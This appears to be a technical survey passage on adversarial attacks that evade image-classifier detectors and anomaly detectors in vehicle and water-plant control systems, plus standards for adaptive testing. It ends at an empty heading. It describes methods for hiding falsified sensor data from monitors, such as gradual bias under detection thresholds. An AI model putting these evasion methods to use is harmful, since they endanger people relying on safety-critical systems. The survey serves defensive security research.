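Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network to recognise attacks, three used principal component analysis, two used other statistical tests, and two checked how the classifier responded to blurring or randomness. None reconstructed images with a VAE or a GAN.

Many of the detectors had seemed effective because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. One, which used the classifier's inner layers as input, caught 99% of FGSM and similar attacks on CIFAR-10. Its best version caught 81% of Carlini–Wagner attacks that made no attempt to evade the detector, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. An attacker who knew the detector could evade it by increasing the average $L_2$ change from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still invisible.

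The detector most similar to a generative one estimated how probable an image's hidden features were among training images of the predicted class. It worked on handwritten digits when attackers did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the attacked images had a higher estimated probability than the originals, even though the attack was not designed to raise it. On digits, an attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector succeeded. It changed images by an average of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network, and people could begin to notice the larger change.

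The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much its predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack's loss was badly scaled, and replaced it with one based on fooling many copies of the network at once, each with random parts switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result had overstated the detector's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times as large as before, though they were still too small to see.

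### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) is much closer to the Vanderbilt detector. It trains autoencoders on normal images only. A detector rejects images with a large reconstruction error, and a "reformer" replaces each remaining image with its reconstruction before classification. On CIFAR-10, further detectors compare the classifier's outputs for the image and its reconstruction.

MagNet performed very well against attackers who knew the classifier but nothing about the defence. On digits, it rejected or correctly classified over 99% of the images from nine of the ten attacks tested, and 92% from the tenth. For the $L_2$ Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the share of images rejected or correctly classified rose from 0% without the defence to 93.7% with it. When the attacker knew the reformer, every attack on it succeeded.

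Meng argued that this was unavoidable, because any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, and proposed keeping the defence's parameters secret, like cryptographic keys. The system would hold several different autoencoders and pick one at random for each input. With eight autoencoders, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 80%. But the attack could not handle the detectors, so Meng tested the reformer alone.

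Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, did not need the secret parameters. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for a small change that worked against all of them:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; \|\tilde{x}-x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j} J\left(A_j(\tilde{x}), y^{\text{target}}\right) + \lambda_2 \sum_{j} \max\left(s_j(\tilde{x}) - h_j,\; 0\right)$$

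Here $A_j(\tilde{x})$ is the reconstruction by the attacker's $j$-th autoencoder, and $s_j$ and $h_j$ are the score and threshold of the $j$-th copied detector. The attacker made the copies stricter than the real detectors, flagging 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed the copies would probably pass the originals too.

The attack succeeded on 99% of digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. The average $L_2$ change grew from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. A change of 0.45 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image shifts each colour value by about two of the 255 brightness levels.

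They also defeated APE-GAN, which cleans images with a GAN, every time. The cleaned images were further from the originals (5.8 on average) than the attacked images were (4.3). The attack had made the GAN increase the perturbation instead of removing it, which is a danger for any system that acts on a restored observation.

### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Before classifying an image, PixelDefend replaces it with a nearby image to which PixelCNN assigns a higher probability. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier against perturbations of up to 8/255. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradient would vanish over so many steps and take too much computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced the accuracy to 9% using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

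Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that its generator can produce. An adaptive attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. But the same study found adversarial examples among the generator's own images $G(z)$, which were close to a normal digit but received the wrong label. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged. Defense-GAN resisted some attacks because its imperfect search returned a different image.

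A detector that scores images by inversion error can miss adversarial images that the generator can produce, because some latent input reproduces each of them with zero error. A better search for the latent input that most closely reproduces an image would lower the false-alarm rate but also make these attacks more reliable.

### Defences that had already tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, most designers of defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, though no single attack strategy worked against every one. Many of the designers had originally used an attack too complicated to optimise well, or had attacked only part of the defence.

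*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains one reason joint attacks on detectors fail. With a fixed weight λ, the attack may waste part of the perturbation pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right answer. With a smaller λ, the attack may fool the classifier but leave the detector's score above the threshold. The best value of λ can also change during the search.

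Their selective attack avoids the weight altogether. At each step it works on the classifier if the classifier is still right, and on the detector if the classifier is already wrong. The two goals may still pull against each other, so that each step undoes the last one. The orthogonal attack therefore removes the conflicting part. If $a$ is the gradient of the goal being pursued and $b$ the gradient of the other, the attacker follows

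$$a_{\perp} = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b$$

Suppose the gradients of the first and second losses are $a = (3, -1)$ and $b = (0, 1)$. A step against $a$ would raise the second loss. Removing the component of $a$ along $b$ gives $(3, 0)$. To first order, a step against $(3, 0)$ with the same step size leaves the second loss unchanged and reduces the first loss by nine tenths as much as a step against $a$.

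Bryniarski and colleagues tested four detectors that nobody had broken before. The table shows the share of targeted attacks at a budget of 0.01 that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. It reports the better of the two new attacks for each detector.

| Detector | Success reported by its designers | New attack, 5% false alarms | New attack, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trapdoors that attract attacks | 2% | 100% | 93% |
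| Second network reading the dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Comparison with a transformed classifier | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Statistics of neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 54% |

At a budget of 8/255, the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against all four detectors, with the detectors set to a 5% false-alarm rate. Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild the detector based on neighbouring pixels and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network, so that result is slightly less direct evidence. None of the four detectors uses a generative model.

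The trapdoor detector's results are a reason for caution about the braking tests. The detector had an AUROC of 0.994 against plain FGSM, nearly as good as the perfect detection on the braking system, but it failed completely once the attacker took it into account.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification hinders gradient attacks because it is random and takes many steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). They reported about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at 8/255, higher than the classifiers they compared it with, which were trained on attacked images.

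Stronger attacks later lowered that figure. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss at intermediate steps of the purifier, which gives the gradient a shorter path to the image, and reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points compared with earlier attacks. *DiffBreak* (2025) traced much of the remaining robustness to incorrectly computed gradients and to tests that purified each attacked image only once.

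Testing a defense with a single purification per image overstates its robustness because the outcome is random. Suppose an attacked image fools the classifier in 20% of purifications. The defense appears 80% robust in one trial, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. *DiffBreak* proposed a majority vote over several purified copies, which helped somewhat, and then presented an attack that also defeated the vote.

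These attacks target classification, but an attacker can get the same gradients from a detector that compares an image with its purified copy. Zhou and colleagues report that the diffusion-based detector EPS-AD is also vulnerable to adaptive attacks designed for diffusion models.

### Detectors of generated images in 2026

A more recent test of reconstruction error comes from a neighbouring task, detecting AI-generated images. Several detectors reconstruct an image with a diffusion model or its autoencoder and measure the error, which tends to be smaller for generated images than for photographs. In *Fragile Reconstruction* (April 2026), Jiang, Yi and colleagues attacked three such detectors, each in versions for four image generators. One reconstructs pixels, one measures errors in a latent space, and the third, AEROBLADE, needs no training and applies a threshold to an autoencoder's error.

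A 100-step attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all twelve versions to nearly 0%. Random noise of the same size reduced accuracy much less, leaving the first two detectors at about 85% and 75% on images from one generator. Computing gradients through the many reconstruction steps had previously needed too much memory. Jiang and colleagues treated the process as a differential equation and solved a second equation backwards to get the gradient, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

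Attacks computed on one detector left a second detector, trained on a different generator's images, with an accuracy of about 50%. Jiang and colleagues explain that the attacked detector usually puts every image into the same category. An alarm system that flagged every attacked image would be working as intended, so this result is weaker evidence of evasion than the near-zero figures.

Purifying the images first did not help either. Accuracy mostly stayed near 50% under attack. Even on unattacked images, purification reduced the three detectors' accuracy to between 51% and 63% because it erased the small errors they depend on. This problem is specific to this task, and purification does not affect a distance network in this way.

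The task only resembles detecting attacks on a control system. An attacker on one of these detectors has to change only one output, whereas an attacker on the braking system has to change the distance estimate and keep the score low. But the braking attacker has the advantage of starting with a normal image, whose score is already low.

The attack changed the pixel-based detector's reconstruction error by about 90% of its original magnitude, because that error was tiny to begin with. A blurry VAE has larger errors, which a small perturbation changes proportionally less, but it also needs a higher threshold. The study shows that reconstruction through a large modern generative model is not in itself an obstacle to an attacker with the right gradients.

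### A robust detector contains a slow robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that makes the long series of failures less surprising. Let $F$ be a classifier with a detector attached, which outputs either a class or the rejection symbol ⊥, and let $d$ be a metric, such as the $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance. $F$ is robust at distance ε on an image $x$ with true class $y$ if two conditions hold:

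$$F(x) = y, \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(\tilde{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ whenever }\; d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

The first condition excludes a detector that rejects everything. From $F$, Tramèr builds a classifier $C$ that never rejects:

1. Given an image $\tilde{x}$, compute $F(\tilde{x})$. If it is a class, output that class.
2. If $F$ rejects $\tilde{x}$, search all images within ε/2 of $\tilde{x}$ for an image $x'$ that $F$ accepts, and output $F(x')$. If there is none, output a random class.

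The claim is that wherever $F$ is robust at distance ε, $C$ gives the right answer on every image within ε/2.

The proof starts with an image $x$ on which $F$ is robust and an attacked image $\tilde{x}$ with $d(x,\tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon/2$. If $F$ accepts $\tilde{x}$, it must output $y$ because $\tilde{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so $C$ is right.

If $F$ rejects $\tilde{x}$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself is within ε/2 of $\tilde{x}$ and $F$ accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but by the triangle inequality

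$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\tilde{x}) + d(\tilde{x},x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Since $x'$ is within ε of $x$ and $F$ accepts it, $F(x')$ must equal $y$. So $C$ is right in this case too. Averaged over all images, $C$ fails at distance ε/2 no more often than $F$ fails at distance ε. On unaltered images, $C$ is at least as accurate as $F$, because it gives the same answer whenever $F$ accepts. ∎

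The same argument appears in coding theory, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Nobody can run $C$, because its search would cover about $10^{925}$ images even if it tried only two settings for each of 3,072 colour values. But $C$ needs no training data beyond what $F$ used.

Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. If it accepted an attacked image with the wrong class at distance ε, the point halfway between that image and the original would also have the wrong class. That point is within ε/2 of the original, so this would contradict the classifier's robustness. The theorem is stated for any metric, but this step needs a halfway point. One always exists under the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances,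 but not always when distance is the number of changed pixels, because no image lies halfway between two that differ in one pixel.

### What the reduction implies for strong claims

The theorem turns a detection claim into a classification claim, for which there are better benchmarks. A detector's robust error is at most the sum of its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the reported rates at an $L_2$ budget of 4 were 20% false alarms, 19% misses and 5% ordinary error, which would give at least 56% robust accuracy. By the theorem, this would imply a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, compared with 10% for the best classifier known in 2021.

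Tramèr compared the robust classifiers implied by 14 published detectors with the best robust classifiers of the time. Twelve detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best, but none of their papers mentioned such a breakthrough. One of these detectors, built on generative classifiers, claimed at least 80% robust accuracy against perturbations of 26/255. This implied a classifier with the same accuracy at 13/255, where the best accuracy was 44%. Adaptive attacks broke this detector and twelve other defences in 2020.

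The theorem does not prove these claims false, since a slow classifier might be much more robust than a fast one. A good detector could then exist without any progress in practical classification. Tramèr doubts this because robustness seems to be limited by the amount of training data, and the construction adds none. Classifiers trained on attacked images already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, so they do not seem to lack computing power. The argument is persuasive, though it rests on the methods known in 2021.

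Among defences with mathematical guarantees, detectors withstand perturbations about twice as large as classifiers do at similar accuracy, which is the factor that the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr lists had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

### Distances instead of classes

Tramèr treats only classification, but the main theorem carries over to regression without loss. A distance estimator with a detector is robust at ε with tolerance $r$ if it meets two conditions. It must accept the normal image and give an estimate within $r$ of the true distance $y$, and for every image within ε of the normal one, it must either raise an alarm or give an estimate within $r$ of $y$. As before, when the detector rejects an input, the slow estimator uses the estimate from any accepted image within ε/2 of that input.

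The proof still works. If the detector accepts an image within ε/2 of the normal image, the estimate is within $r$ by assumption. If it rejects the image, the search succeeds because the normal image is within range. The image the search finds is accepted and lies within ε of the normal image, so its estimate is also within $r$. The slow estimator's error is therefore at most $r$ at distance ε/2. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the tolerance, so it also covers a rule that forbids only overestimates.

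The converse holds with twice the error tolerance. Suppose an estimator $g$ has an error of at most $r$ on every image within ε/2 of a normal one. A detector can compute the range of $g$ over all images within ε/2 of each input, reject the input if the range is wider than $2r$, and otherwise report the middle of the range. A normal image passes, with an error of at most $r$. If an attacked image at distance ε from a normal one passes, its range includes the estimate for the image halfway between them, which is within $r$ of the truth. The middle of the range is at most $r$ from that estimate, so its error is at most $2r$.

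A tolerance of 1 m is reasonable for the braking system, since the car should stop 1 to 3 m short of the obstacle. Claiming that the detector catches every harmful attack with ε = 0.02 then implies that a slow distance estimator, learned from the same few thousand images, can stay accurate to within 1 m under any attack with ε = 0.01. This is a very strong claim, though it may be less absurd than its CIFAR-10 counterpart because one simulated road is far more uniform than photographs of ten kinds of object. There are no established benchmarks for robust distance estimation to compare it with.

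The theorem has two limits that matter for cars. It applies to each input separately, so it does not directly cover an alarm that comes a few frames after the first wrong estimate. It also needs the triangle inequality, which patch attacks violate because two changes, each confined to a small patch, can together alter opposite corners of the image, and no small patch covers both. Tramèr leaves patch attacks as an open question.

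### Higher costs, secrecy, randomness and robust training

Detectors have usually added little to the visible change an attack needs. MagNet increased the necessary change by 37% on digits and 50% on CIFAR-10, and the attacked photographs still looked normal. The attacks also take little computing time. Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes on one graphics card for their CIFAR-10 attacks and a few hours for ImageNet. These results weaken the argument that a detector is useful if it makes attacks harder, even if it does not stop them.

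Keeping the networks secret is a better defense, since few attackers will have a car's exact networks. Carlini and Wagner measured how much secrecy helps on images of digits. To fool an undefended network, an attacker had to change an image by 2.05 on average with access to that network, and by 5.1 when working on a substitute. Adding a detector to the secret network raised this only to 5.3, an increase of 4%, so most of the protection came from hiding the classifier.

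Meng's comparison with cryptographic keys also has a weakness, because an autoencoder trained on similar data is nearly as useful to an attacker as the original, whereas a nearly correct key is useless. Keeping the autoencoder secret works better if the training data is also secret and hard to imitate, but road scenes are easy to collect.

Randomness had the best record in the 2017 survey, and Carlini and Wagner called it the most promising direction. It mainly made a known network about as hard to attack as an unknown one. Attackers have since removed much of that benefit by averaging gradients, and *DiffBreak* raised the further problem of repeated attempts. The attack with 32 copies suggests that attacks on one autoencoder often work on another, which would limit the benefit of MagNet's random choice among them.

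The most promising defense combines detection with robust training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. By Tramèr's converse, a classifier that is robust up to some distance can be turned into a detector that is robust up to twice that distance. Certified classifiers make an approximate version practical, in which the system rejects any image unless it can prove that nearby images get the same class.

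Simply adding a generative defence to a robust classifier has worked less well. PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained classifier no additional robustness. Jiang and colleagues trained two of their detectors on attacked inputs. The pixel-based detector stayed at 0% to 3.4% accuracy under attack, while the latent-space detector reached 23% to 90%, depending on the image generator. This difference is consistent with the attacks distorting the latent-space errors proportionally less.

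### Standards for an adaptive test

A test should first state what the attacker knows and may change. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a credible attacker should at least know the defence's design and training method and be able to submit inputs. It also rejects limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Rejecting such limits is too strict only for attacks that must be computed frame by frame.

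The designers should freeze the defence, including all thresholds, before building the attack. If they change the defence in response to the attack, they need a new attack on the new version. The attack should use the gradients of both the component and the detector, try several weights λ as well as the selective and orthogonal methods, and average over any randomness. It should also vary how strongly the component errs. One detector in the 2018 study missed attacks that made the classifier highly confident in the wrong class, even though these attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

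A failed attack needs checking too. The 2018 study lists several signs that the gradients are at fault:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack that cannot see the network does better than one that can.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the success rate.
- With no limit on the perturbation, some attacks still fail.

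The last check, running the attack with an unlimited perturbation budget, is simple for an image detector. The attacker can then replace the image with a normal image of something else, which fools the system and passes any detector. If PGD still finds no successful input, the search is not working.

Results should include the success rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, for which Carlini and Wagner suggest 1%. When a study uses several attacks, it should count an image as safe only if all of them fail on it. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images, each alone would suggest 50% robustness, but an attacker who tries both always succeeds. Tramèr's comparison with the best robust classifiers takes almost no extra work to add, and would have cast doubt on most of the detectors he surveyed before anyone attacked them.

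Finally, other people need to be able to attack the defence. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 survey came without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before testing them. Designers have little reason to keep improving a failed attack on their own work, and another group produced the decisive attack on most of the defences described here.

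## Adaptive attacks inside control loops

The attacks on image classifiers had to fool a network on a single image and could use as much computing time as they needed. An attacker inside a control loop has to keep deceiving the system while the car or plant is running. The attacker has to produce each false observation within milliseconds or seconds, and other sensors may contradict it. These constraints defeat simple attacks, but researchers have found ways around most of them, usually by assuming the attacker has extensive access.

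### Plausible false scenes

SHIFT, the attack by Sun and colleagues that defeated DMBP and DP-DQN, changes what an image shows instead of adding noise to it. A diffusion model trained on normal play or driving generates the next image from the last four observations and actions. The attack steers this process towards images that make the agent choose a bad action, and away from images that an autoencoder reconstructs badly. The joint attacks on classifiers have the same two goals.

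SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O continues the true history but alters part of the scene. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians and cyclists from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues the false history that the agent has already seen. It made the car appear to have passed a crossing that was still ahead.

The table shows results for attacks on an agent protected by DP-DQN in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The third column gives the share of steps at which the false image changed the agent's action.

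| Attack | Mean reward | Actions changed | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 |
| PGD, budget 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 |

Without an attack, an undefended agent scores 34.1 in this game, and DP-DQN scored 28.8 in Sun and Zheng's own tests. PGD therefore did practically no harm to DP-DQN, while SHIFT-I removed nearly two thirds of its reward. In the driving simulator, an undefended agent scored 40.3 without an attack, and SHIFT-I reduced DP-DQN's score to 4.8 and DMBP's to 6.2.

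SHIFT also did damage when it attacked only a quarter of the steps, but this limit applies differently to its two versions. SHIFT-O passes on the real image at the other steps. Under this attack, DP-DQN scored 28.0 in Freeway, about the same as without an attack, but still lost in Pong, with a mean score of −9.2. SHIFT-I generates false images at every step and steers them towards bad actions at only a quarter of the steps. It reduced DP-DQN's score in Freeway to 7.4, but still required complete control of the camera image.

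### Changing the meaning, matching the history, staying near the truth

Sun and colleagues define three properties of an ideal false image. They start from the set of valid states, those the game or simulator can reach.

- It changes the meaning if the valid state closest to it is not the true one.
- It matches the history if that closest state could have followed from the agent's recent observations.
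- It stays near the truth if the recent observations $o_i$ differ little in total from the true states $s_i$, so that $\sum_i \|o_i - s_i\|$ is below some limit.

PGD with a small budget produces images that are consistent with earlier frames and close to the true image, but it leaves the pedestrians where they were. SHIFT-O changes the meaning of the scene and leaves most of the image alone, but a pedestrian who vanishes between two frames is inconsistent with the history. SHIFT-I changes the meaning consistently across frames, but its images drift so far from the truth that a single real image would expose the attack.

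Sun and colleagues call this a fundamental trilemma, but they do not prove it, and they leave finding a better attack as an open problem. Their definitions seem to allow one if the attacker introduces the error gradually. Suppose a false scene shows the car ahead one centimetre further away than it should be, then two centimetres in the next frame, and so on. Each image shows a valid scene that could have followed the previous one and is close to the truth. After 100 frames, the error is a metre. The trade-off therefore depends partly on speed, because a sudden deception must be inconsistent with either the previous frames or the true scene.

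### How detectable the false scenes are

The reconstruction errors in the table come from the attacker's autoencoder, which also guided SHIFT. PGD did not optimize for low reconstruction error, so the comparison mostly confirms that the guidance worked. A defender would use a different autoencoder. SHIFT's advantage might carry over to it, since the attack on MagNet transferred well between autoencoders, but these figures do not establish that.

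They also suggest an advantage for the defender. PGD at 1/255 changes an 84-by-84-pixel image by at most 0.33 in the $L_2$ norm, so untouched frames probably have an error close to 3.45 too. SHIFT's frames, at about 1.0, would then be much easier to reconstruct than real ones. The Vanderbilt detector's one-sided p-value would rate them as exceptionally normal, but a two-sided p-value would flag them. An attacker who expected a two-sided test could aim for a typical error instead of the lowest possible one.

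Sun and colleagues tested two simple detectors that measure how much the image changes from one frame to the next. One raises an alarm after three unusual changes in a row, and the other is a CUSUM detector. Both caught PGD at 15/255 but missed SHIFT, PGD at 1/255, and a one-degree rotation of the whole image. Evading these detectors is therefore weak evidence that an attack is hard to detect.

A third test used a detector that identifies diffusion-generated images by their unusually small reconstruction errors. It recognised 95% to 98% of the diffusion model's ordinary output but only 3% to 5% of SHIFT's frames. Sun and colleagues suspect that the steering pushes images off the diffusion model's manifold and so raises the error. If they are right, the same frames have an unusually high error under one generative model and an unusually low one under another, and a defender could look for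 that combination.

### Why small biases accumulate

A small error in one observation does little harm if the next observation corrects it, but a steady bias is more dangerous because its effects can accumulate in the physical system.

ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, work out how fast this happens in a linear system with a Kalman filter. A Kalman filter predicts the system's state, compares the prediction with the sensor reading, and corrects its estimate by a fraction of the difference. That difference, the residual, is also what many detectors monitor. If an attacker keeps the residual off by a small constant amount, the filter makes the same small false correction $b$ at every step. With a single state variable, the error $e$ caused by the attack follows

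$$e_{k+1} = \rho\,(e_k + b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k = b\sum_{m=1}^{k}\rho^m$$

Here ρ is the share of an error that survives one step when the system is left to itself. There are three cases:

- If ρ is below 1, the error levels off at $b\rho/(1-\rho)$.
- If ρ equals 1, the error is $kb$ and grows for as long as the attack lasts.
- If ρ is above 1, the error grows exponentially, but so do the false readings needed to keep the residual small, and they soon leave the normal range.

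A false correction of 1 cm, applied 20 times a second, produces an error that never exceeds 9 cm when ρ = 0.9 but reaches 60 cm after three seconds when ρ = 1. Many of the most important quantities in control have ρ = 1 because no natural force restores them. For example, a car that has drifted sideways does not slide back into its lane, and an overfull tank stays overfull until someone drains it.

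Small deviations can accumulate in the controlled system, but most detectors do not add them up in the same way. In a CUSUM detector, a bias that contributes less than the allowance never builds up. An attacker can therefore keep increasing the harm without increasing the evidence of an attack.

The braking system is less exposed to slow deception by realistic scenes. Its network estimates the distance afresh from each image, so there is no stored estimate to corrupt. The normal run ended 1.83 m short of the obstacle, so to cause a collision, an attacker must make the network overestimate the distance by more than 1.83 m near the end of the run. Making an obstacle 2 m away look 4 m away means drawing it at half its width. A proportional error is easier to hide, but it shrinks as the car approaches. If every estimate is 10% too long, the car stops when the estimate is 1.83 m and the true distance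 is 1.66 m. Adversarial pixel noise avoids this problem because it need not change the obstacle's apparent size.

Small errors can also grow inside the software. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the attacker shifted another vehicle's perceived position by at most 0.5 m in any frame, and the victim's prediction of that vehicle's path was off by up to 10 m on average. The error grows because tracking and prediction modules extrapolate. At ten frames a second, a false sideways drift of 10 cm per frame looks like a speed of 1 m/s, which over three seconds would move the vehicle's predicted position 3 m, most of the width of a lane.

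Existing defences caught fewer than 13% of these attacks. Some of them compare entire feature maps, and the attack changes only about 50 of roughly 140,000 locations, so averaging hides the difference. A defence that checked only the objects relevant to the car's next decision caught 58% to 84%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. Averaging reconstruction error over a whole camera image hides small changes in the same way.

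### A lane departure from one false sensor

The vehicle study applies the theory of accumulated bias to attack a simulated electric car. The car measures its yaw rate, heading and sideways position in the lane, and the attacker falsifies only the position reading. In this limited-knowledge attack, the attacker does not know the car's dynamics, Kalman filter or detector, and relies mainly on generative models instead. A recurrent network learns to generate the false readings using recordings of normal driving. An autoencoder stands in for the unknown detector, and another network penalises readings unlike the recorded ones.

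The car left its lane for 3.37 seconds and was up to 2.51 m off course. During the attack, the detector that monitors the residual raised alarms on 0.7% of samples, fewer than the 0.9% in normal driving. Ud din and colleagues then tested five published intrusion detectors, each set to a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Sensors it monitors | Trained on this attack | Attack samples caught |
|---|---|---|---|
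| CANet | The falsified one | No | 0.1% |
| INDRA | The falsified one | No | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | Several | No | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | Several | Yes | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | Several | Yes | 27.9% |

INDRA detected 98% to 100% of attacks of four older kinds, including replayed readings, but almost none of this kind. Because INDRA is a recurrent autoencoder, this failure is directly relevant to generative detection.

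The detectors that compare several sensors did better than their percentages suggest, because an alarm rate of 25% is easy to tell from the usual 1%. If samples were independent, a set of 100 normal samples would contain ten or more alarms less than once in ten million times, and the car collects 100 samples in a tenth of a second. Real samples are correlated, so this would happen more often. The alarms may also come late, because these detectors respond to the car's actual drift, as measured by the other sensors. A plot of alarms against the car's position would have been more useful than a single percentage.

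The claim that the residual looks the same as in normal operation is also too strong. The detector's statistic averaged 2.21 under attack and 3.01 in normal driving. Each of the three sensors normally contributes about 1, so the drop is roughly what we would expect if the false readings had almost none of a real sensor's noise. If successive residuals are independent, as they should be in theory for a Kalman filter, the one-second average normally varies by only about 0.08, far less than this drop. A detector that also checked for too little sensor noise would catch the attack, at least until the attacker added realistic noise.

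When the attacker could not read the other two sensors, the peak deviation fell to 0.83 m. The lane allows 0.9 m on each side, so this limit on access turned a dangerous attack into a fairly harmless one. In a second test, with a simulated truck connected to real vehicle electronics, the attack changed the speed by 7.7 km/h while the detector's alarm rate stayed normal.

### Hiding damage in water systems

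An attacker in a water plant may already be damaging the process, for example by opening a valve, and just need to conceal it. This requires lowering only the detector's score, which is easier than fooling a distance network and a detector at the same time.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina et al., 2019) describes attacks on autoencoders that reconstruct all of a plant's readings and raise an alarm when the average error is too high. On data from a real water distribution testbed, the detector flagged 68% of the time steps under attack, but only 12% after the attacker altered the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors.

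Unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings, replaying old normal readings caused more alarms than it prevented, because the old values contradicted the live ones. Researchers had regarded replay as a very strong attack. In the successful attacks, the attacker chose false values that fit the readings they could not change. One version used full knowledge of the detector. The other used an autoencoder trained on recorded normal data to make abnormal readings look normal within milliseconds, and it also worked against detectors with different network designs.

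Industrial plants usually have fixed rules as well as learned detectors. In one water treatment plant, for instance, the inlet valve must be open within 12 seconds of the tank level falling to 500 mm. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that these rules easily caught attacks computed against the learned detector alone. The detector predicts the next readings with a recurrent network and feeds the prediction errors to a CUSUM test. An insider who knew the detector completely, but could see only whether data passed the rules, satisfied both and reduced the detector's accuracy by more than 50% on average.

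That figure overstates how much the attacks concealed, because accuracy counts false alarms as well as missed attacks. Jia and colleagues added noise that hid real attacks and also noise that made normal operation look like an attack. In one test on the treatment plant, the detector still caught 84% of attacked data, and much of the loss in accuracy came from false alarms. False alarms are not evasion, but they are still harmful because operators who get many of them may switch a detector off.

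The rules added little protection because they depend mainly on whether valves and pumps are on or off, so small changes to sensor readings rarely break them. Two defences are much harder to evade together when they constrain the same quantities in different ways. A mass balance would add such a constraint on the sensor readings. The water level can rise only as fast as inflow exceeds outflow, so an attacker who falsified the level sensor would also have to falsify the flow meters to match.

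### Sensors the attacker does not control

In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the best measurement of how much an independent sensor reduces crashes. They attacked OpenPilot's cruise control in simulation by slightly altering the part of the camera image that shows the car ahead. With no safety features, all 1,000 attacked runs ended in a crash. A simulated driver and limits on acceleration reduced the crash rate to 82.6%, and emergency braking that used the same compromised camera did not reduce it further. Emergency braking with its own, untouched camera reduced it to 48.7%.

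The independent camera triggered emergency braking in every run, but nearly half the runs still ended in a crash because the attack changed the car's speed so gradually that braking began too late. A detector with a perfect detection rate can still fail to prevent crashes, and a test that stops at the first alarm, as the Vanderbilt attack tests did, cannot show this failure.

The simulation also merged camera and radar data into one estimate, but this evidently did not protect the car, even though the attacker altered only the camera data. A merged estimate lies somewhere between the false reading and the true one. A detector can instead compare the two readings before they are merged and raise an alarm when they disagree.

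The braking system could make such a comparison with its speed sensor, because the estimated distance to a stationary obstacle should fall by the distance the car has travelled. If the speed reading is accurate to 1%, the error in the distance travelled could reach about 0.96 m over the 96.2 m of the normal run. The distance network's ordinary error adds roughly half a metre. The check would have to tolerate both errors, so an attacker could hide a drift of about 1.5 m, slightly less than the 1.83 m the car had to spare.

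This check constrains only changes in the estimate, so it misses an attack that adds a constant error from the first frame. It also fails when the obstacle moves. A radar that measures the distance directly would avoid both problems if the attacker cannot reach it. As ud din and colleagues conclude, choosing which sensors to install and which to keep on separate networks is a security decision.

### Time, precision and access

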